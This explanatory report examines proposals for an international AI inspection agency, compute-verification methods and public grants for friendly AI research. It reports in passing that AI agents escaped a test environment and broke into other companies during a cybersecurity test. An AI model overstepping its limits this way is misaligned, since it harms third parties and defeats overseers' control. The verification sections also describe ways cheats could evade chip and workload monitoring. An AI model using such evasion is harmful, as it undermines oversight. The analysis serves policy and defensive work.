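### Will the great powers accept it?

In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the US totally rejected international efforts to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". In February 2026 the US was one of only two countries to vote against appointing the UN's scientific panel, although the panel can only write reports.

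China is more open to international bodies, at least those it helps to shape. In July 2025 its premier proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with headquarters in Shanghai. He presented it mainly as a way to share the technology and coordinate rules, which would be much less intrusive than letting foreign inspectors into Chinese laboratories.

Supporters of an agency can reply that great powers change their minds. The Soviet Union would not accept the Baruch Plan in 1946, yet it joined the IAEA in 1957 and later helped draft the NPT. By then it had its own bombs and wanted to stop other countries from getting them. The US and China might similarly come to fear a third country's AI, or a terrorist's, more than they fear inspection. But the precedent suggests that the two countries would exempt their own laboratories.

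Other countries could begin without them and use their markets as leverage. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, argued in a video message to the Bridgetown summit that companies should have to accept the Paris principles before selling in a market. This resembles Trager and colleagues' trade penalty, applied directly to companies. Companies would want to sell to a group that includes Japan, Britain and Canada, and Macron said that 18 heads of state and government had now signed. But the threat depends on the members' willingness to do without American models, and their own businesses would be the first to complain.

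### What poorer countries would get

Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, told the summit that small states often have no say in rules that affect them. She agreed that a frontier laboratory should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to the laboratory's models in an emergency. She wanted the kill switch to be a condition of the sale. A small country could write that condition into a contract without waiting for a treaty, if the seller wanted its business enough to agree.

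An agreement between Washington and Beijing would be quicker to negotiate than one among 190 governments, and might prevent more harm. It would also set the rules for all other countries. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the Global Dialogue had never taken part in any discussion on AI, which supports his claim that only the UN represents the whole world.

The IAEA offers countries technology in exchange for inspections. This exchange would be harder to arrange for AI, because a country without a frontier laboratory has little to inspect. Such a country could still help by joining, because a developer who wants to avoid the rules will look for a country that has not joined. Participants in Bridgetown proposed that governments, companies and charities give countries a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of chips. An agency could make inspection a condition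 of using a pool, though a few regional pools won't persuade a government to join if it could attract a large data centre instead.

### Power in few hands

Guterres told the summit that power was moving from states to "a small number of companies and persons". *UN chief warns about 'killer robots' amid AI debate* (Moyo, 2026) reports that he had made a similar point when opening the General Assembly's debate on 22 September, calling the new power "highly-concentrated". If he is right, governments may be building an agency with the wrong members. A diplomat cannot promise that a model will stay in its test environment, and most governments could not tell whether it had.

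But companies still depend on governments. They need permits, electricity, export licences and courts, and the US could close any American laboratory by passing a law. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that Guterres argued on 16 September that isolated, unverifiable pauses will not solve the problem, and that slowing down takes "more than good intentions". Only governments can supply what else a slowdown needs.

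An agency could also concentrate power. Whoever ran a MAGIC-style consortium would control the most capable AI in the world, with no competitor to expose its mistakes. Altman's warning in New Delhi about one company or country applies equally to one international organisation. An inspectorate is less worrying because it never owns the models. Its founders could limit the danger further by having different bodies write the rules, inspect and impose penalties, and by making the agency's powers expire unless members renew them. These limits would slow the agency down, and it would need to act quickly if a model escaped.

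### What corporate members would change

Governments are the IAEA's only members, so Barrat's wish to include corporations is a real departure, but he did not explain what they would be allowed to do. Older organisations have tried several arrangements:

- **Advice.** Companies join the ITU's technical work, while governments keep the votes on its treaties.
- **Votes.** In the International Labour Organization, representatives of employers and workers vote alongside governments on labour standards.
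- **Direct inspection.** Under the Euratom treaty, European Commission inspectors deal with nuclear companies themselves, and the Commission can take away a company's nuclear material if it breaks the rules.

Direct inspection of companies would make the most difference. When OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026, an agency built like the IAEA would have had to ask the US government for access, and the government could have refused. If OpenAI had been a member under rules like Euratom's, inspectors could have asked the company directly for its logs. Corporate membership could also start sooner, since OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Paris declaration even though the US government did not.

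A company that joined voluntarily could leave if an inspection became awkward, so companies would need a reason to stay. Access to the markets of member countries would be a strong reason, and warnings from other members would be a weaker one. The US government could still forbid an American company to reveal what it knows, as it might have done with the encryption flaws. Military laboratories, the developers that Barrat worried about most in 2014, would stay outside the agency.

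Letting companies vote is the riskiest part of the idea. Developers should help write the tests because they know their models best, but a company voting on whether a competitor has failed a test has a stake in the result. It may vote to fail the competitor to win its customers, or to pass it in the hope of being treated the same way later. The founders could give companies seats on the technical committees and leave findings and penalties to governments. They would also have to make membership compulsory for any developer above a set size, because large developers can otherwise stay away, as Google and Meta did in Paris.

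## What AI inspectors could count and check

Inspectors from an AI agency would need a substitute for the plutonium and enriched uranium that nuclear inspectors measure. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges or detect traces of fissile material, but that AI capabilities have no equivalent. Inspectors may also need to be as capable as an advanced model to judge it, a problem they don't face when weighing uranium. Most proposals therefore have inspectors count something physical that a dangerous model needs, usually chips.

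### Six candidates

A good substitute for plutonium would be easy to count, scarce, hard to hide and closely related to the danger.

| | Can inspectors count it? | Is it scarce? | Can a cheat hide it? | Does it track danger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Yes, by serial number | Yes | In small numbers | Roughly |
| Data centres | Yes | Large ones are | Small ones, easily | Roughly |
| Electricity | Yes, by meter | No | Among other heavy users | Weakly |
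| Model weights | No | No | Easily | Closely |
| Code | No | No | Easily | Partly |
| Researchers | Yes | The best ones are | Not for long | Weakly |

Chips are the best candidate overall because so few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten explain in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all the advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that goes with them, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. An agency could count new chips at a handful of factories.

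It would have more trouble with chips already sold. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace much of the rest. That would leave about a million chips, or 5% of the total, unaccounted for, a gap that would set off an alarm at a plutonium plant.

Large data centres are hard to hide because of their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100 uses about 10 megawatts (MW) and releases the heat through cooling towers or large chillers, which look odd beside a building of only 2,000 square metres. One program that searches satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chiller as a hotel or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

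Inspectors also cannot reliably identify an AI data centre from its electricity use. AI data centres draw power steadily day and night, but so do cold stores and cryptocurrency mines, and the largest American mines use up to 500 MW.

A model's weights are more directly tied to the danger than any building, but inspectors cannot account for them by inventory, because a thief can copy weights or code and leave the original in place. The theft of 8 kg of plutonium, by contrast, would leave a shortfall in the plant's records.

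Researchers are easy to count, and two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would monitor where they work. But a list of employees reveals little about what they are building. Researchers may be more useful as witnesses. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says whistleblower programmes are simple enough to start now, although their success would depend on how many people knew the secret and how loyal they were.

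A count of chips shows how large a model a developer could train, but not whether the model would be friendly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) uses the amount of computing in a training run as a proxy for danger because researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to write a better rule.

### Which nuclear tools carry over

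In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) reviews 24 tools that the IAEA uses to judge a country's nuclear programme. She sorts them by whether their information comes from the country itself, the agency's own inspections, or other sources such as news reports. For each tool, she looks for a counterpart in model development and in computing, then considers how complex the counterpart would be, whether it would need several governments, who would be willing to use it, and whether it could start within about a year. She takes no side on whether the world should have an "IAEA for AI".

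She thinks the IAEA's database of public information would be the easiest tool to transfer. Software searches the web for nuclear keywords, refreshes the collection twice a day and tags each item by country and facility. Analysts then each spend between five minutes and an hour a day confirming or discarding items. She rates an AI version highly feasible because independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission, using model announcements, patents and shipping records.

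Voluntary reporting would need some adapting for AI. Some countries tell the IAEA more than they have to, such as their exports of uranium ore. AI companies already publish "system cards" describing their models' abilities and risks, and could also report incidents, outside audits and the results of attempts to misuse the models. Krawec gives this a medium rating because it depends on the companies' goodwill.

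She gives a low rating to the AI version of a nuclear plant's inventory, in which a data centre would confidentially list its chips, servers, memory and cooling equipment. No international body has the power to demand such a list. An AI agency could not use many of the IAEA's other tools unchanged, because they measure nuclear material and computation leaves no dust for inspectors to sample.

Krawec rates how easily someone could start using each tool, not how much it would catch. A database of public information would probably miss a secret project, although an exile group's announcement did expose Iran's enrichment programme in 2002. The inventory would catch more. It may also be more feasible than she thinks, because the US already requires something close to it. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), foreign data centres with advance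 US approval to receive controlled chips must keep inventory logs and report twice a year. Chip inventories could therefore spread as a condition of sale before any treaty exists.

### An inspection from start to finish

Avellar and Grunewald worked out inspection procedures for the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls, and think that later international agreements could use them too. They do not cover in detail how to check what the chips are computing. Naci Cankaya of MIRI has sketched a way to do that between rival governments. An inspection of a data centre with 32,000 chips that combined the two might go like this:

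1. **Chip registry.** The manufacturer records each chip's serial number and owner in a central registry. Whoever sells the chip on updates the entry.
2. **Site declaration.** The operator sends the agency a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks, delivery records and the names of the staff who will meet the inspectors.
3. **Physical visit.** Inspectors compare a random sample of chips with the registry, make sure that the equipment runs, look for tampered labels and take photographs that record the time and place.
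4. **Workload check.** Devices on the network cables record the traffic between servers. The operator keeps the records and gives the agency a short code computed from them, called a hash, which would no longer match if anyone altered them. The agency later picks records at random, and a sealed computer on the site re-runs that work to see whether it was what the operator declared.
5. **Anomaly report.** Inspectors list the chips they verified, any discrepancies and the operator's explanations, and recommend a further investigation if they need one.

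Inspectors do not have to test every chip. Suppose the operator has secretly sent away 1% of them and put dummies in their place. If inspectors test 300 chips at random, the chance that they miss every dummy is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

Inspectors have to test the chips properly. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly set out non-working replicas of the missing servers, with the right labels and serial-number stickers. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

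Between visits, an agency could check a chip's location by timing its replies. A trusted server sends a message that only that chip can answer. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km in a millisecond, so if the answer comes back within 10 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 1,000 km away. The method cannot locate a chip that is switched off, and a skilled smuggler might falsify the timing. A cruder check is to recall a few chips at random and give their owner 24 to 48 hours to deliver them to the nearest American embassy.

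The workload check is the least developed step. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, calls the design a working draft and asks experts to point out its mistakes. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a related way to collect raw evidence of what a cluster computed, but does not cover undeclared chips. Baker and colleagues think cheats could probably evade all such technical checks until researchers make substantial progress.

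Even with a perfect recording, a hash might fail to match because of cheating, faulty software or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. Nuclear inspectors know this kind of ambiguity well. The agency would deter nobody if it excused every mismatch, but it would soon wreck the agreement if it treated them all as violations. Cankaya wants both sides to agree beforehand on how much more the operator must reveal at each stage of an investigation, until they can tell whether the mismatch was an error or deliberate cheating.

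### How many chips a large training run needs

A training run of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (FLOP) would use five times as much computation as Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4. A chip about as fast as an H100 can perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, but it spends much of its time waiting for data, so this example assumes it achieves 40% of that rate.

useful speed of one chip = 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second

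work of one chip in 90 days = 4 × 10¹⁴ × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

chips needed = 10²⁶ ÷ (3.1 × 10²¹) ≈ 32,000

At 10 MW for every 10,000 chips, the run needs about 32 MW. Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre operating in September 2026, had an estimated capacity of 946 MW, according to Epoch AI's "Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026". The run would use about 3% of that capacity. An operator using the whole site with equally efficient chips would finish the run in three days.

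The two cases call for different inspections. With a secret 32 MW data centre, the inspectors' main task is to find it, and a site that large is conspicuous. Colossus 2's location is already known, but counting its chips would not reveal whether its owner had spent three days on a forbidden model. A monthly visit could easily miss that, so the agency would also need a continuous record of the workload.

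The legal limit strongly affects what inspectors must find. Four of the draft agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would ban training above a fixed amount, and the strictest limit is a thousand times lower than the loosest.

| Size of training run | Chips for 90 days | Power | Would it stand out in satellite images? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP (the loosest limit) | 320,000 | 320 MW | Yes |
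| 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,000 | 32 MW | Yes |
| 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 10,700 | 11 MW | Barely |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,200 | 3 MW | Probably not |
| 10²⁴ FLOP (the strictest limit) | 320 | 0.3 MW | No |

In the middle row, better methods let a developer train an equally capable model with a third of the computing. The developer then needs 10,700 chips instead of 32,000, and its data centre is almost small enough for satellites to start missing it. Another threefold gain in efficiency reduces this to about 3,600 chips and 4 MW. Even without better methods, a developer can train the model on 10,700 chips by running them for 270 days.

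The last column also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined government might conceal 10,000 chips. They think concealing 100,000 would be difficult, but they cannot entirely rule it out.

### How fast a fixed limit goes stale

Training efficiency has improved quickly for years. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on each year's public data with each year's public methods. They found that between 2019 and 2025 better data cut the computing needed for a given ability level 12-fold, and better model designs cut it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. At that rate the computing needed falls to a third in about 21 months, so a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would be out of date in less than two years.

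Their largest experiments used only 10¹⁹ FLOP, one ten-millionth of the run above. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help large training runs much more than small ones, so the gain at the frontier may have been greater. This helps inspectors a little, since a cheat with a small secret cluster would benefit less from the latest methods than a developer with a large cluster.

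Progress has probably sped up since then. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Pretraining loss is the logarithm of the perplexity that OpenAI wants to limit. It fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and has since fallen by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

A computing limit becomes outdated only when gains in efficiency let developers do more while staying under it. A falling loss does not show that this has happened, because OpenAI could also have lowered its loss by using more chips, which the limit would cover. But *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who believes that efficiency accounts for a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

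A less alarming explanation comes from gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, who argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the recent pace is partly catching up. Averaged over the two slow years and the nine months since February, the loss fell by roughly 0.06 a year, a little under three times the earlier rate.

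These figures allow a rough estimate of how long a limit would last, assuming that efficiency used to improve at the rate Patel and Han found and that it sped up as much as the loss did.

| Assumption | Time for a threefold gain |
|---|---|
| No acceleration | 21 months |
| Acceleration averaged over the slow years | 8 months |
| The full acceleration since February 2026 | 3 months |

The shortest time is a lower bound, because at least some of the acceleration must have come from larger training runs. Even so, a limit that took two years to negotiate might be out of date on the day it came into force. The agency would need the power to lower the limit without a new treaty, much as NIH could revise its DNA guidelines without going to Congress. Each reduction would also bring smaller data centres under the rule, which are harder for inspectors to find.

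A limit on pretraining would also miss improvements that developers make to a model afterwards. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which supports Kaplan's objection to a limit on perplexity. Inspectors would have to count the computing used both during and after pretraining.

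### What a chip count misses

A limit on training does not prevent harmful use of a model that already exists, whether by a careless owner or by someone who has stolen a copy. OpenAI's agents, for example, were taking a cybersecurity test when they broke into other companies in July 2026. An agency could try to check what people are using models for, but running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) concludes that such checks would be reliable only if inspectors monitored virtually every relevant cluster.

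Developers may also be able to spread training over many sites. If they could link 32 data centres of 1,000 chips each, none of the buildings would stand out in a satellite image. Koopmanschap and Barten expect training methods that work over slow connections to make any given limit harder to enforce. They propose tracking chips from the factory, because a registry works equally well whether a buyer puts 32,000 chips in one building or in 32. Inspectors would then have to search only for chips sold before the registry began.

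Vadim Kozyulin, a senior researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told the news site Lenta.ru in October 2026 that an AI version of the IAEA was unlikely because the technology's spread is hard to control. He said that anyone who wants a sweeping ban has to explain how it would be verified, and that verification is technically "practically impossible". He pointed to the secrecy of advanced projects, the large number of users, the overlap between civilian and military uses, and the ease of building AI into other systems.

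Kozyulin is right about finished models, which anyone with a copy can use. Weapons are especially hard to inspect, and in *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) also expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile military devices. That puts the battlefield robots that worried Barrat in 2014 outside what inspectors could check.

His reasons apply much less to training a new frontier model, because of the chips it needs. The number of places to inspect is also manageable. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide. That estimate is probably too low, but the IAEA already inspects more than 1,300 nuclear facilities.

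### Protecting secrets

A data centre contains customers' private data and a company's most valuable models, so its owner has good reasons to distrust inspectors. Under Cankaya's design, confidential data never leaves the building, even in encrypted form. The agency receives only hashes and answers in an agreed format, such as whether a sampled piece of work matched its declaration. Each government relies on processors it made itself, because the other's chips might have hidden functions. Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than a tenth as much as what it monitors, and ideally less than a hundredth.

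A country may find it harder to keep the locations of its data centres secret. A complete chip registry would also serve as a list of targets, the same problem raised by inspectors' reports on Iran's nuclear sites. Keeping the registry confidential might not reassure a government that expected an attack.

### What works today

| Problem | Proposed answer | How far it has got |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggled chips | Timing a chip's replies | A rough prototype for the H100; Nvidia is developing its own version |
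| Missing or fake chips | Visits to test a random sample | Established, but vulnerable to fraud |
| Large secret data centres | Satellite images, permits and sales records | Works above about 10 MW if nobody is hiding the site |
| Small secret data centres | Whistleblowers, interviews and spies | Available, but nobody knows how reliable they would be |
| Forbidden work at a declared site | Network recordings and re-runs of samples | Designs and early research |
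| Copied weights | Better security before the theft | No method recalls a copy |

Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre much sooner than they could check what the chips are doing. Baker and colleagues recommend voluntary trials by companies and contests in which experts try to defeat the monitoring equipment. An American developer would not need a treaty to install network recorders in one of its own data centres and invite outsiders to try to carry out a forbidden training run undetected. The company and its government would then learn how much the recorders miss before anyone relied on them to check a rival's data centre.

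## Public grants for friendly AI research instead of regulation

A government can pay for research into friendly AI without a treaty, a team of inspectors or the consent of any company. In *Accelerating AI* (2010), John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, argued that the United States should fund such research instead of banning or heavily regulating AI. He set the modest goal of creating a machine with human-like abilities that "will not autonomously decide to harm humans".

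### The argument, premise by premise

1. **States will not give up a military advantage.** The US military had ten Predator drones in use in 2001 and 180 by the end of 2007. If the US abandoned AI, hostile governments would have more reason to develop it.
2. **Nobody can verify a ban.** A nuclear bomb requires a lot of infrastructure, and international bodies still cannot reliably check that nobody is building one. AI has many possible routes, and research on it "can be done in a garage".
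3. **Officials cannot write the requirements.** They do not know what a friendly AI project would have to do, and they have no clear definition of the finished product.
4. **Friendly AI is a realistic prospect.** Animals are selfish because evolution rewarded selfishness, and AI need not come from evolution. An AI is more likely to be indifferent to people than to hate them, and programmers can cure indifference more easily by making it weigh human values.
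5. **Therefore the government should fund friendly AI and give it a head start.** If it stays ahead in computing power, it can help people find ways to prevent the dangers of other AI.

The first three premises count against a ban, so the case for grants depends mostly on the fourth. McGinnis did not claim to be certain of it. He accepted that a malevolent AI might emerge unexpectedly, or from a method that improved AIs by having them try to defeat each other. The attacks by OpenAI's agents showed that he was right to worry about indifference, but sixteen years after his essay, researchers have not found it easy to fix.

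### How the grants would work

McGinnis modelled his grant programme on project selection at the NIH, the agency that had turned the Asilomar scientists' advice into conditions of funding. Researchers would submit proposals, and panels of computer and cognitive scientists would pick those designed both to advance AI and to add appropriate safeguards. The programme would start small and cheap, and the government would expand it once it had demonstrably advanced friendly AI.

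Suppose one team proposes a faster learning method with no safeguards, another proposes a better off-switch that doesn't make AI more capable, and a third proposes a planning system that solves harder problems and asks a person before it does anything irreversible. Only the third project clearly meets both of McGinnis's conditions.

He preferred grants to prizes because a prize's organisers must say in advance what will win it. Prizes suit goals that are difficult, feasible and easy to measure. In 2007, for example, the Pentagon's research agency held a race for driverless cars, and anyone could see which cars finished the course. Nobody could describe friendly AI, or even a milestone towards it, that precisely. A grant pays for an attempt, so the panel only has to compare proposals.

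This reasoning is also a problem for his own plan. If the government cannot define friendly AI, it will struggle to judge whether the programme has made progress towards it and deserves more money. Panels might recognise smaller achievements, such as a reliable way to detect when a model is lying. But if panels can measure such achievements, the government could also offer prizes for them.

### Bill Joy and the Singularity Institute

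McGinnis argued mainly against Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems. In a widely read essay for Wired, Joy (2000) called for "relinquishment", an end to developing technologies that are too dangerous, including some kinds of robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology. McGinnis treated an oath for scientists as Joy's main way of achieving this. He replied that many scientists would refuse to take the oath, governments would not let others keep it, and industry would pay them to break it. He added that even willing scientists could not predict which discoveries would lead to dangerous AI.

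These are good objections to an oath, but Joy also proposed a verification system like the one for biological weapons, but on a far larger scale. It would include checks online and at physical sites, and new legal protection for the secrets that inspectors would see. The oath was meant to support this system by encouraging scientists to report violations.

Joy's example was badly chosen, because the treaty on biological weapons has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after signing it. More usefully, he explained that the US had already given up such weapons on its own because they were expensive to develop but easy for others to copy, so developing them would have created new threats to the US. The same is true of an AI model that a thief can copy. In *Promise and Peril*, a reply to Joy, Kurzweil (2000) argued that these technologies were inevitable and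 recommended ethical guidelines and oversight instead.

The Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, also considered relinquishment impossible. McGinnis reported that it seemed to want the government not to intervene in AI, and said that he, by contrast, wanted public support. The text he cited is more favourable to his idea than this suggests, because in it Yudkowsky opposed regulation but recommended "selective support", which means speeding up the technology one prefers. Selective support can do some good with only a few supporters, whereas a law has no effect until its backers have enough power to pass it.

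Yudkowsky, however, would probably have disliked McGinnis's panels. He doubted that a committee of distinguished scientists could solve friendliness when a committee could not solve AI. But he was writing about boards with the power to enforce their ideas, and a funding panel can do less damage. If a panel backs the wrong theory, it wastes money and may mislead some young researchers, but other researchers can ignore it, whereas a regulator can impose the wrong theory on everyone in the field.

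MIRI has since moved much closer to Joy. Its researchers drafted the 2025 treaty that would ban large training runs.

### The premises in 2026

Military rivalry remains a serious obstacle. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* describes a dispute over the US Department of Defense's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal court granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction, and the case has intensified debate about whether to use language models in autonomous weapons.

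Unlike Barrat, McGinnis welcomed robots on the battlefield. He thought an army that risked only machines could use non-lethal weapons more often, and that robots might eventually distinguish civilians from soldiers better than other weapons do. He also trusted the US to restrain its own military AI. His premise shows only that great powers will not abandon AI altogether, but they might still accept a narrower limit that applied equally to their rivals.

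The garage premise has aged badly. A training run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 32,000 advanced chips for 90 days. At a rental price of about $2 an hour for each chip, the cost is

32,000 chips × 24 hours × 90 days × $2 ≈ $138 million

Hobbyists and most universities cannot pay that. McGinnis allowed for change by limiting his claim to "current levels of technology". Part of his claim is still true, since a clever researcher can think of a better training method without many chips, and anyone can download an existing model and modify it at home.

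Losing this premise also weakens McGinnis's conclusion less than one might expect. AI now needs conspicuous infrastructure, as nuclear weapons do, but he thought inspectors could not verify a nuclear ban either. Anyone who rejects his conclusion must therefore have more confidence in nuclear inspection than he did. His doubts are supported by Iran's uranium, which inspectors have not verified, though the small number of countries with nuclear weapons is some evidence against them.

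His third premise still has defenders. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, expect that regulating AI effectively will be unusually difficult, even compared with earlier new technologies. The dispute goes back at least to 2003, when the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, in his *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, accused the Singularity Institute of ignoring politics. Yudkowsky challenged him to name one enforceable regulation that would improve the chances of a safe outcome. Hibbard replied that unsafe AI was highly probable without regulation, and that he did not claim to have all the answers on how to regulate it.

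The challenge is easier to meet today. Rules about sealed test environments, for example, can be specific enough for an inspector to check. They would not make a superintelligence friendly, which was Yudkowsky's concern, and nobody can yet write a rule that would. McGinnis was right that officials cannot define the final goal, but they can require some useful precautions.

### Whether panels choose good projects

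McGinnis assumed that peer review, in which experts judge other experts' proposals, would pick the right projects. Economists tested this in 2015 on more than 130,000 grants that NIH had funded between 1980 and 2008. After accounting for each applicant's field, past publications, previous grants and institution, they found that a score about ten percentile points worse was still associated with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 14% fewer patents. The panels were evidently learning something from the proposals that wasn't in the applicants' CVs.

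Fang, Bowen and Casadevall reanalysed the same data in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* and found the scores much less predictive. They looked only at the 102,740 grants with scores in the best 20%, because NIH now rarely funds grants with worse scores. Within this group, the scores explained only about 1% of the variation in productivity. A randomly chosen highly cited grant had a better score than a randomly chosen less cited one about 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Seventeen percent of the grants with a perfect score produced no citations.

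Both findings can be true. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (Gigerenzer, Allen and colleagues, 2025) suggests that panels can recognise the top 2% of proposals and the weak ones but cannot rank those in between. The cutoff for funding usually falls within this middle group.

Lindner and Nakamura, two NIH employees, argued in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* (2015) that citations are a poor test of NIH's review panels. They pointed out that the few projects funded despite worse scores are not typical of projects with those scores. NIH also asks applicants to address reviewers' criticisms before it funds them, and a good review may therefore improve a weak project enough to make its original poor score look like a mistake.

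Reviewers also disagree with each other. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, studied 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found reliability of between 0.50 and 0.65, where 0.75 counts as good. Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the proposals. Adding reviewers raises it. If one reviewer has a reliability of r, the average of k reviewers has

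reliability = kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.3, a typical figure in earlier studies, a panel needs seven reviewers to reach 0.75. Replacing unusually harsh or generous reviewers would do little, because these habits accounted for only about 3% of the disagreement. Hesselberg and colleagues expect clearer criteria to help slightly more. Friendly AI has no clear criteria, so its reviewers would probably disagree more than most.

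Averaging the scores tends to favor safer projects, because novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high marks (Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, *Choose Your Moments*, 2023). That would be a serious fault in friendly AI research, where the accepted ideas may all be wrong.

Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers pick the best 20% of proposals and then fund some of them by lottery. This would suit friendly AI research fairly well, because it would spread the money over several theories while nobody knows which is correct. The panel would still have to exclude dangerous projects, and none of this research shows how well it could do that. Citations measure other scientists' interest in a paper, and a method for building a more dangerous AI might interest many of them.

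### What governments pay for now

Britain's AI alignment project is the closest thing to McGinnis's programme. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reports that it began in July 2025, a week after the White House called for similar funding. At the launch, Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, called alignment "one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time", according to the UK government.

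By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 42 countries and shortlisted 101. Its staff helped the shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets, and then expert reviewers and a moderation board chose 60. The average grant is about £450,000.

Only about one application in 13 succeeded, so the reviewers were probably choosing among good proposals that nobody can rank reliably. They may have done more good by helping with the shortlisted plans than by scoring proposals. The selection criteria required applicants to show that their work was relevant, feasible and innovative but, unlike McGinnis's, did not require them to make AI more capable.

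Only part of the project's support is public. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* lists Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic among its backers, as well as OpenAI. Their money and computing power are useful, but a researcher who hopes for another grant may hesitate to publish something that embarrasses these companies. The project's future is also uncertain. In February, Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) reported that a second round was due later in the year. The AI Security Institute has since said that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

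Governments spend more on AI research in general. Britain gave £60 million to AI laboratories at Oxford and University College London (Saran, 2026, *Oxford and UCL labs receive £60m AI funding boost*). The US committed over $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, which uses AI to speed up science in 278 projects (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*), though overall US spending on scientific research is set to fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*).

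| Purpose | Amount | Multiple of the Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project, first round | £27 million (about $36 million) | 1 |
| AI laboratories at Oxford and UCL | £60 million (about $80 million) | 2 |
| Chips for one training run of 10²⁶ operations | $138 million | 4 |
| Genesis Mission | Over $5 billion | 140 |
| Private investment OpenAI was reportedly seeking in September 2026 | At least $30 billion | 830 |

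The table somewhat exaggerates the neglect of safety, because companies also do alignment research. But grants of this size cannot give friendly AI the head start in computing power that McGinnis wanted. The project's largest grant, £1 million, would pay for about 1% of the training run in the table. Its researchers might still get ahead in understanding, which can be much cheaper. Yudkowsky predicted in 2001 that making an AI friendly would take less than a tenth as many hours of programming as the rest of an AI project.

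Grants pay for research into safer methods, but that research helps only if developers use it, and a company that took no public money can ignore it.

### Whether the money would speed up the danger

McGinnis's panels would fund only projects that advance AI, so the programme might bring dangerous AI closer. The risk depends on whether dangerous AI arrives before a reliable way to make it friendly. Suppose the AI is ten years away and the safety method is twelve. A grant that brings both forward by one year still leaves people exposed for two years. If it brings the safety method forward by three years and the AI by one, they arrive together. If it does the reverse, the gap grows to four years.

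McGinnis gave several reasons for developing AI faster, though he did not put the objection in these terms. Other countries would develop AI anyway, and he trusted them less than the US and its allies. A friendly AI that was more advanced than other AIs could help contain them. He also thought AI would help governments spot the dangers of other fast-moving technologies, such as biotechnology, in time to act.

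The encryption flaws that AI models found in 2026 are some evidence for this last benefit, although the same models could have helped an attacker. McGinnis expected AI to help only to the extent that it "remains beneficent", which is what the grants are supposed to achieve.

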